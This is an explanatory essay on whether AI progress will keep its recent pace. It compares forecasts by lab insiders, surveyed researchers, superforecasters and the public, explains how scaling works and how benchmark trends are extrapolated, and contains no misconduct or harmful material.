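# Whether AI Progress Will Keep Its Pace for Years: Insider and Outsider Expectations and the Role of Scaling

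## What the question asks and who disagrees about it

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved fast since about 2020, largely because a few companies have trained ever more capable models on ever bigger computers. People who work at these companies mostly expect rapid progress to continue for years, while many academic researchers, professional forecasters and members of the public have expected less. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on the company's website that 2027 could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining, the first stage of building a model. On the same day, Tadepalli (2026) wrote in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that AI was unlikely to match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027.

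Both forecasts could come true, because Pachocki was talking about the speed of one kind of research and Tadepalli about a level of ability and a date. Tadepalli accepts that AI already speeds up AI research to some extent. Much of the wider argument is also between people forecasting different things. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, wrote of such forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that "different people are talking about different things."

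### Three meanings of "the pace will continue"

Someone who says that AI will keep its pace may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is *continuation*, which means that models will keep improving, perhaps more slowly than they have recently. *Steady pace* means that they will keep improving at the recent rate, and *acceleration* means that the rate will rise.

The gaps between these are big, because some common measures of AI ability grow by doubling. Take an imaginary model that can finish programming tasks which cost a skilled person one hour. If that length doubles once a year, it reaches 4 hours after two years. If it doubles every four months, it reaches 64 hours. If it doubles every four months in the first year and every two months in the second, it reaches 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Continuation is true in all three cases. (Even a constant doubling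 time means larger gains in hours each year, so a person who pictures a straight line and a person who pictures steady doubling can both say "steady" and mean different things.)

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, describes three outcomes as plausible up to 2030. Progress could slow or flatten because data or energy runs short, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically because AI begins to speed up AI research.

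Few prominent sceptics in 2026 deny that AI progress will continue, at least for the next few years. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls current capabilities impressive but disputes the steady pace that benchmark charts show. He argues that the tasks AI completes reliably in real research work at OpenAI and Google are far shorter than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening. His earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), instead challenged predictions of acceleration, in particular recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems that design and train their own successors will set off a feedback loop.

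On the other side, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicts acceleration, which contradicts Naam. According to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), he told a conference in December that progress sped up sharply in 2026 and that he expects it to speed up again in 2027. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, is harder to classify. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he told a Toronto audience that the current pace cannot last indefinitely, that there is no evidence of a slowdown within four years, and that recursive self-improvement could bring rapid acceleration. A sceptic who says the boom cannot last agrees with Christiano's first point but disagrees with him about when it will end.

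A forecast therefore needs an end date. In its review *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours expects the main drivers of progress to continue until at least 2028 and to meet bottlenecks around 2030. On that view, the claim that the pace will continue for years is true for two years but doubtful for ten.

The question also needs a baseline. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR estimated that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If Anthropic holds that speed through 2027, its progress will be faster than in 2025 but no faster than in autumn 2026, so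 whether it counts as acceleration depends on the baseline. METR cautions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it is.

Other disputes seem to be about pace but are actually about whether AI will reach a certain level of capability. Usually that level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which 80,000 Hours defines as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, or superintelligence, which is more advanced still. Tadepalli's main argument depends on this distinction. He says faster AI research is evidence that AI can automate AI research, but is little evidence that the resulting AI will then master everything else, because other fields may need data that somebody has to collect first. A person could accept METR's whole estimate and still agree with him.

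Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, also argues about when AI will reach a given level of ability. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) seriously doubts Musk's claim that AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, and notes that Musk made a similar forecast in 2024 for the end of 2025. That missed date is a good reason to distrust Musk's next one, but it is much weaker evidence about the pace of progress, since models can improve very quickly and still fall short of "anything digital".

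In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) distinguishes the direction in which AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change, and holds that the strongest sceptical arguments challenge only the speed and scale. This describes Naam's view well but Marcus's less well. Marcus says that AI has solved approximately none of ten sample challenges he set at the end of 2024. If he is right, that casts some doubt on the direction too.

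### What a model can do and what the economy does with it

Marcus also argues that the global economy has barely changed, citing weak productivity estimates from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Although this is decent evidence about the economy, it is poor evidence about the models, because economic effects can come years after technical advances. Williams notes that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live.

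Part of the lag comes from causes unrelated to AI, such as firms that are slow to reorganise, laws that require a human signature, and customers who want to deal with a person. Another part arises because jobs mix tasks that AI speeds up with tasks that it doesn't. Suppose a software engineer spends 20 hours a week writing code and another 20 deciding what to build and talking to colleagues. A tool that makes the coding ten times faster cuts the week's work from 40 hours to 22, so the engineer gets through about 1.8 times as much. 80,000 Hours uses a similar example to show how AI could become superhuman at coding while humans remained the bottleneck.

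Reliability works the other way and can make the effect arrive in a rush. If booking a hotel takes 20 steps and an AI gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the whole booking about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. A modest gain in ability has turned a useless product into a useful one. (The sum assumes that one slip ruins the job, which is too harsh on a model that can notice its mistakes and repair them.)

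Some economic effects are already large. 80,000 Hours puts the revenue of frontier AI companies at around $100 billion a year and says it has grown more than threefold a year since 2022. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of the leading systems, with use above 50% of the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures measure demand for AI, not how much more the economy produces because of it, so they are compatible with Marcus's figures.

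Capabilities and economic effects aren't fully separate, though, because revenue pays for the next round of computers. If AI stayed a clever assistant for narrow tasks, its revenue would eventually stop growing, investors would put in less, and capabilities would improve more slowly. Weak economic effects could therefore cause a slowdown in capabilities later, even though they don't prove that progress is slowing now.

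### How companies build and run a model

In Pachocki's simplified account of AI development, developers build a large computer, use it to train a model on a very large body of data, then apply various techniques to draw out the abilities the model has latently acquired. "Scaling", which means improving models by using more computation, data or parameters, refers to something different at each stage.

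**Pretraining** comes first. A model is a neural network, a set of billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) arranged in layers. Developers feed it text and code, and it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. This happens trillions of times. The result is a *base model*, which has learned a great deal about the world because that knowledge helps with prediction.

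Scaling at this stage means using a bigger network, more text and more calculation, or compute. Developers track the result by the *loss*, the average error in predicting text that the model has not seen. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as those inputs grow. 80,000 Hours reports that the compute used for training has grown more than fourfold a year. Better methods also make each unit of compute roughly three times as effective every year, a gain called *algorithmic progress*. The two gains multiply, so "effective" compute grows about twelvefold a year.

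**Post-training** turns the base model into something people can use. A base model continues text in the style of the internet, and the result is often useless or bizarre. In one form of post-training, human raters pick the answers they find most helpful, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make such answers more likely. In another, developers give the model problems with checkable answers, such as maths puzzles. The model writes out a chain of reasoning, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Both are forms of *reinforcement learning*. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI became confident it could scale the training of reasoning after seeing results in mid-2023. Scaling here means using more problems, more attempts at each and more realistic practice tasks. According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement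 learning has grown from a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 to more than half.

**Inference compute** is the computation a model performs when somebody uses it. A model can use more of it by reasoning for longer before it answers, or by attempting the same problem a thousand times and returning the most common answer. OpenAI found that o1, an early reasoning model, kept getting more accurate on coding problems as the company let it think for up to 100 times longer than normal. Developers also build *agents* by connecting a model to a memory and to tools such as a web browser, so that it can plan, act, look at the result and plan again. Scaling now means spending more per task, a cost that recurs with every use, whereas a company pays for a training run once.

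Gains at one stage can improve another. For example, a developer can let a model think for a long time, keep the good answers, and train the next model to produce them quickly. Claims that scaling has stalled may refer to only one stage. In 2024 many observers said pretraining had stalled, just as reinforcement learning on reasoning was taking off. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements come increasingly from post-training and inference, though more compute for pretraining continues to help.

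A different doubt is whether scaling alone can produce human-level AI, however well it works. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that scaling language models alone will not do so. Yet 80,000 Hours reports that LeCun now expects AGI within "several years", so his disagreement is at least as much about how to reach it as about when.

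### Who is forecasting

A *lab insider* works at a frontier AI laboratory and can see unreleased models or internal data. Pachocki and Altman are insiders, as is Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish says that people outside the laboratories struggle to judge how fast research is going because most of it happens inside them. For example, Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that progress made one sudden jump and its rate otherwise stayed the same. He thinks this argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

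An *outside expert* is an AI researcher, economist or evaluator without routine access to such information. *Superforecasters* are generalists with top records on past forecasting questions, and most of them do not specialise in AI. *Members of the public* are everyone else. They know AI mainly from the news and released products. Few of them ask chatbots doctoral-level science questions, so they can miss large gains in reasoning.

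These groups overlap. METR is an outside evaluator, but from 12 August to 29 October 2026 Anthropic gave it data on training and compute, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. During those eleven weeks, its researchers probably knew more about Anthropic's progress than most insiders at rival companies did. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, although they give it access and free use of their models.

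People also move between insider and outsider roles. Christiano was an early researcher at OpenAI and now advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs a research nonprofit, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so any of the expert labels would fit him. LeCun has left Meta and launched a start-up that pursues the alternative he favours, which gives him a financial stake in being right about scaling, much as his former colleagues have. The field also changes so much in a year that inside knowledge quickly becomes outdated after someone leaves.

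University researchers who accept company grants or computing time are a milder case, because they may gain an interest in the outcome without seeing any unreleased model. The report by Bengio and colleagues has an even looser tie to the companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all reviewed it, but its independent writers kept full discretion over the content.

The most useful test for separating insiders from outsiders is probably what a person could see on the day of the forecast, with employer and funding weighed separately. Even then, the label does not determine a person's view. Pachocki, an insider, credits OpenAI's steep gains of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. METR, an outsider, attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty.

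## What insiders, other experts and the public expect

Leaders of the frontier laboratories give some of the earliest dates for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that some credible forecasters, including lab leaders, put AGI one to four years away, which means 2027 to 2030 counting from early 2026. Language models drafted the review and the human researchers checked it. The two big surveys of outside experts give median dates of 2042 and 2050, which are 12 to 23 years later. It is unclear how much of this gap is real disagreement, because the groups were mostly answering different questions.

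### What people at the laboratories say

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and of the insiders' dates, this will be the easiest to check. Because a company may set a target partly to motivate its staff or impress investors, the target is weaker evidence of what OpenAI believes than a stated probability would be. It is also a narrower goal than AGI. If Tadepalli is right that skill at AI research won't automatically carry over to other fields, OpenAI could meet its target on time while AGI remained years away.

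Other insiders have made forecasts about speed. Altman expects progress to accelerate again in 2027, which is a fairly bold forecast because a merely steady year would prove him wrong. Pachocki said only that an avalanche of advances in pretraining was conceivable, so an uneventful 2027 would hardly count against his claim. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic has announced it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models.

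All of these come from executives or official company statements, and ordinary employees might answer differently in an anonymous survey. There is little evidence about what those employees expect. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some from universities and some from laboratories including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The interviewees agreed that AI could come to improve itself recursively, but they disagreed about when. The academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers about explosive growth. Still, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Twenty-five interviews are too few for a reliable median date, but the same interviewers did at least question both groups.

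Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

### Surveys of published researchers

The longest series of dates forecast by experts comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed authors at top AI venues since 2016. It mainly asks when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption. The table combines respondent counts from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* with dates from several accounts of the surveys, including Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round.

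| Survey round | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task | Years away | Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Between 2016 and 2024, survey respondents' expected wait for machines that can do every task fell by 27 years. Eight of those years had passed by 2024, and the expected date itself moved 19 years earlier, to 2042. Most of that shift came between summer 2022 and October 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. Another five years of it came in the 14 months to December 2024, when AI Impacts ran its latest survey. The results came out only in September 2026, but respondents had answered before seeing any of the progress of 2025 or 2026. A new survey would quite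 possibly give an earlier date.

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of six venues in 2023. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people replied, about 10%, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. With a response rate that low, people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to answer. Grace's team looked for such bias in the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. This eases the concern, but nobody can check the opinions of people who didn't reply.

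The survey team thinks the sample also probably under-represents insiders, meaning researchers at frontier companies, because these companies publish less and less at the venues from which the team draws its names. This makes the survey a reasonable measure of outside opinion but a poor one of the whole field. The pool has also changed over time. For AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the team contacted researchers who had published at only two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, so a little of the later shift may come from asking different people.

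Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains how analysts calculate the date. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, combine all the curves, and find the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%. Fitting and combining the curves both require judgement, and other choices could give a somewhat different year.

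In the 2023 round, that combined curve was very wide, reaching 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The outside researchers, taken together, therefore gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do everything, including physical work, by the start of the lab leaders' range. The same respondents also gave at least even odds that by 2028 an AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch or download and fine-tune a language model by itself, so their late dates for high-level machine intelligence didn't come from low expectations for the near term.

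### How wording moves the date

The last column of the table gives a reason for caution about all such numbers. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes how AI Impacts asked some participants when machines would be able to do every *task* and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation*. The two answers were 69 years apart in 2023 and still 56 years apart in 2024.

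The two answers are inconsistent if both are read as forecasts. An occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can take blood, give medicines, lift patients and calm frightened relatives better and more cheaply than a nurse, they can do the nurse's job. All occupations should therefore be automatable by the time all tasks are. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but the group's answers are inconsistent by more than half a century.

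Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation takes longer because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. That explanation doesn't fit the question, which was about when occupations become *automatable*, meaning machines could do them whether or not any employer uses the machines. Portfolio reports that the survey team is unsure why the difference is so large. One guess is that "tasks" makes AI researchers think of coding and translation, while "occupations" makes them think of nurses, plumbers and judges.

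The headline date uses only the earlier of the two answers. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) describes its own omission of the occupation answers as biased. Quoting 2042 as "what AI researchers expect" leaves out the researchers who said 2098. Under both wordings, the expected date moved earlier between 2022 and 2024, but the date for every occupation moved by 66 years, much more than the date for tasks.

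The way a question is framed also affects forecasts. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some people received a probability and had to name the year, while others received a year and had to name the probability. Sarma and colleagues estimate that this kind of framing can move a date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, which is about as large as the low end of the gap between lab leaders and outside experts.

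The same forecaster can also give different dates for when AI will be able to do most office work and when it will be doing a large part of it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He also gives a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after it reaches that level, which would put his second date at around 2044.

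### A panel of experts, superforecasters and the public

AI Impacts contacts a new sample in each round. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, surveys the same panel repeatedly over three years, so it can show whether people change their minds. The experts include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute weights to match the US population. Most of the public participants had been especially engaged in earlier research, so they may follow AI news more closely than most Americans do.

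The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
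- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, and the year they would expect this to happen if it did. The median answers were 80% and 2050 among experts, and 80% and 2047 among superforecasters.

This is a high bar, because a system that beat excellent lawyers, programmers and accountants but lagged behind in a single office job would fail. A footnote to the same post sets it higher still, at *top* human performance. A majority of the panel could also agree only some time after such a system exists.

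The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they considered 80% likely. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%. On the same assumption, they gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, so their overall chance is about 20% by 2039 and would reach 50% around 2057. These overall figures are rough because they treat the experts' median answers as if they all came from one person.

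The wave also included a question about METR's *time horizon*, which avoids arguments over the meaning of AGI. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Respondents predicted when a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

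The experts' forecast of 2030 seems inconsistent with their answer to another question in the same wave. They expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would pass eight hours in autumn 2027. Even if it passed eight hours at the very start of 2030, each doubling after 2026 would have to take more than two years. The public expected almost the same progress during 2026, to 3 hours, but its date of 2037 implies roughly seven years per doubling afterwards. Medians from separate questions don't have to fit together exactly, but this mismatch is large. Either these groups expected a drastic slowdown to start in 2027, or many panellists never worked out what their short-term forecasts implied for the longer term. The second seems more likely, at least for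 the public. The superforecasters' answers are much closer to a steady pace.

Superforecasters have also raised their expectations of AI's impact more than the experts have. In mid-2025 and again in this wave, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The superforecasters roughly halved their gap with the experts in nine months, while the public fell a little further behind.

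That fits the pattern in the panel's earlier waves. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement among the experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. A median forecast of 2050 for AGI is therefore compatible with some experts expecting it very soon and others doubting that they'll live to see it. Even so, the vast majority of the forecasts were far more conservative than lab leaders' claims that superintelligence was imminent.

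#### A number that the institute had to correct

Early in LEAP, the panel considered three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. Panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would pick each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality. The institute first presented their answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the probability of that scenario, which is not what they had been estimating.

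*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* gives an example of why this matters. Suppose every panellist puts the probability of rapid progress at zero, but thinks about a quarter of their colleagues are enthusiasts who will say it was rapid. They would all answer roughly 25%. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute changed its report after the criticism. The 23% is therefore only the expected share of panellists who will say progress was rapid.

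*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) raises a different objection, that even the slowest of the three scenarios describes something close to AGI. A correction to the text can't fix this. If the objection is right, someone who expected only modest improvement by 2030 had no suitable option and had to choose "slow" along with people who expected AI to transform office work. The AGI question in the eighth wave is better on both counts, because panellists gave a probability and could name any year.

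### Doubting the method without expecting a late date

About three quarters of the respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. They were judging a method, so the figure isn't a forecast of slow progress, though sceptics often quote it as one. Someone who thinks the current method will fail may expect a better one soon.

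A recent poll suggests that a fair number of researchers think that. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the poll, states that 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. In total, 66% thought AGI already existed or would within five years. Yet 52.4% said that reaching AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. The two shares add up to 118.4%, so at least 18.4% of the respondents must have held both views, a combination similar to LeCun's position.

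The Cybernews sample is small and was collected by a news site rather than a survey institute, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The spread of opinion is harder to dismiss. Over the same nine days, researchers using the same definition of AGI gave answers ranging from it already being here to it being impossible to build (3.9%). They were just as divided about AI that improves itself. About a quarter said it already exists, and 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years.

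### Forecasting sites and investors

Forecasts from prediction markets and from models that extrapolate computing trends fall between those of the lab leaders and the surveys. Sarma and colleagues place the central estimates of these forecasts in the 2030s. They report that on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from volunteers, the expected arrival of "weak" and "strong" AGI moved from about 50 years away to about five, counted from 2025. The Metaculus questions define AGI with written criteria, and the shift appeared even where those criteria include robotics. Individual forecasters do sometimes move their dates later, however.

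Investment is a less direct forecast. Sarma and colleagues treat it as informative because investors lose money if they are wrong. But investors can profit from AI that writes code and answers customer emails even if it never gets near AGI, so heavy spending mostly shows that they expect revenue, not whether they expect AGI by 2030 or 2050.

### How much of the gap survives when the questions match

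Differences in definition don't seem to explain the whole gap, because stricter definitions often don't go with later dates. The AI Impacts question covers every task, including plumbing and surgery, while LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work. LEAP's target should be easier, at least in that respect, but its experts gave a date eight years later than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, even after another 16 months of progress.

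LEAP is more comparable to an online forecasting exercise by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI might develop. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives 2030 as the 2025 participants' median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. That is about as demanding as LEAP's definition, apart from the limit on cost, but the date is 20 years earlier. This is probably because people who volunteer for a forecasting exercise by a group known for short timelines tend to have short timelines themselves. Two groups of outsiders can therefore give very different dates even when they are asked about nearly the same thing.

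By contrast, in the Cybernews poll, which set a lower bar for AGI, 46.6% of published researchers said that AGI either exists or will arrive within two years. That is at least as early as the lab leaders' range. Some lab leaders may have a similarly low bar in mind, in which case part of their disagreement with the LEAP experts is about how to define AGI.

On the eight-hour software tasks, which are clearly defined, the median forecasts of experts and superforecasters were two years apart, and the public's was seven years later than the experts'. No comparable median exists for lab insiders, whose forecast matters most here. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain some of the disagreement, but that a substantial part remains even among people with the same definitions and information. That seems right, although nobody can yet say how much of the 12-to-23-year gap would disappear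 if lab staff and outside experts answered an identical question on the same day.

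## Why insiders and outsiders reach different forecasts

Part of the gap would probably remain even if everyone answered the same question, because people inside and outside the laboratories see different evidence and interpret it differently. Some of their errors lead them to overestimate progress, and others lead them to underestimate it.

### Recent curves and long histories

Lab insiders tend to forecast by extending a curve that has been rising. Superforecasters more often start from a *base rate*, which is how often similar things have happened before, and then adjust for the case at hand. Because few technologies improve very fast for long, they might start with a low chance of five more fast years before looking at any AI benchmark.

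The main weakness of a base rate is that it depends on which precedent the forecaster chooses. The Princeton researchers Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor point out that industry leaders were too optimistic about self-driving cars for most of a decade. A forecaster who takes those cars as the precedent for AI will expect delays, while one who takes computer chips, which improved exponentially for decades, will expect exponential progress to continue.

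Many people choose a forecast in the middle. Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours review of AGI timelines, later checked his own predictions. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older trend. He often forecast a pace halfway between the two, which turned out too slow.

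That was a reasonable hedge, though. The imaginary model that starts with one-hour tasks reaches 64 hours after two years if the length doubles every four months, but only about 11 hours if it doubles every seven. A forecast with a number of doublings halfway between gives about 26 hours, which is wrong whichever trend continues, but not badly. Missing low once is therefore weak evidence of a bad method, though making the same forecast again after another year of fast progress would be much stronger evidence.

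By spring 2026, superforecasters in the LEAP panel expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks two years earlier than the experts did, so the view that superforecasters simply expect slow change had also become less accurate. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* samples their reasoning about a benchmark that compares AI forecasts with human ones. Many thought AI was good at questions with plenty of data, such as weather and sport, and weaker on geopolitics. Some warned that the test's design might let AI "win" early, since the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024 while AI systems got several attempts. These forecasters considered how the question would resolve, which people who only extrapolate a trend can easily forget to do.

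### How to extend a benchmark score

Two forecasters who both trust a trend can still extend it differently. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 2% to 4% in six months. One forecaster sees a gain of two percentage points, and would expect a score of 10% to become 12% in the same time. Another looks at the *odds*, the number of successes per failure:

- At 2% the odds are 2/98, or 0.0204. At 4% they are 4/96, or 0.0417, so the odds have been multiplied by 2.04.
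- At 10% the odds are 10/90, or 0.111. Multiplying by 2.04 gives 0.227.
- Odds of 0.227 correspond to a score of 0.227/1.227, or about 18.5%.

Multiplying the odds by a fixed number adds a fixed step to their logarithm, ln(p/(1−p)), so forecasters call this extrapolating in *log-odds*. In the table, both forecasters start at 2% and each adds their own step every six months.

| Years from the start | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
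|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two points | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 14% |
| Adding the same step in log-odds | 2% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 26% | 42% | 60% |

Log-odds usually fit better because a typical benchmark has a few easy problems, many of middling difficulty and a few very hard ones. A model whose ability grows steadily will solve only a few problems at first, then many in a short time, and then the hardest ones slowly. Someone who extrapolates in percentage points from the slow start will forecast too little progress. They will also get hardly any warning, because the two forecasts in the table are only two points apart after a year.

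Todd gives this as another reason his early forecasts were too low. In August 2025 he predicted that the best models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 40% by the end of 2025.

No scale makes it safe to extend every curve. Near the top of a test, errors in the answer key can stop scores from rising however good the models become. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach this stage within two years of release, so many of these curves are short. A sudden jump may also have a cause that can't be repeated. Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single data point, and that its gains might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company couldn't sustain.

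But forecasters who wait for more data can miss a real change in pace. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, and noted that they might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* describes the faster estimate as having been "pretty speculative" at the time, because it rested on six data points. METR's update in January 2026 confirmed the faster rate, so anyone who had dismissed those six points would have been using the wrong rate for months.

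The causes behind a trend can change too. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending METR's trend lines much beyond tasks that take a person a month. By then, AI may be automating large parts of AI research, which would steepen the trend, while limits on compute around 2030 could flatten it. A straight extrapolation assumes that neither will happen or that they will cancel out.

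### What the laboratories see first

Insiders also have newer data to extrapolate from. When METR published its findings from inspecting Anthropic on 5 November 2026, Anthropic had three models that the public couldn't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training runs finished in July, August to September, and September to October. Staff could therefore have seen results up to about four months before METR's report.

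Infobae reports that Anthropic's documentation for an earlier release, Haiku 5.5, had put the company's acceleration at 1.7 times. METR arrived at 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models. The report exceeded many outsiders' expectations by far more than the difference between those figures. thezvi reports that safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Since Anthropic had already reported most of the measured acceleration, some of the surprise must have come from outsiders who hadn't read the public figures or didn't believe them.

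Outsiders can also miss public information in more ordinary ways. A survey on AI progress in 2025 asked respondents to forecast the best score by the end of the year on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that the organisers told respondents the best score so far was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median forecast was 62%, but the actual result was 82%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The same forecasters had been very close on FrontierMath. If they had started from 45% and added the same step in log-odds, they would have forecast about 71%, so the outdated figure could explain nearly half of the error on Cybench.

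More data doesn't guarantee better reasoning, however. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026), whose review had access to unpublished material, found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion.

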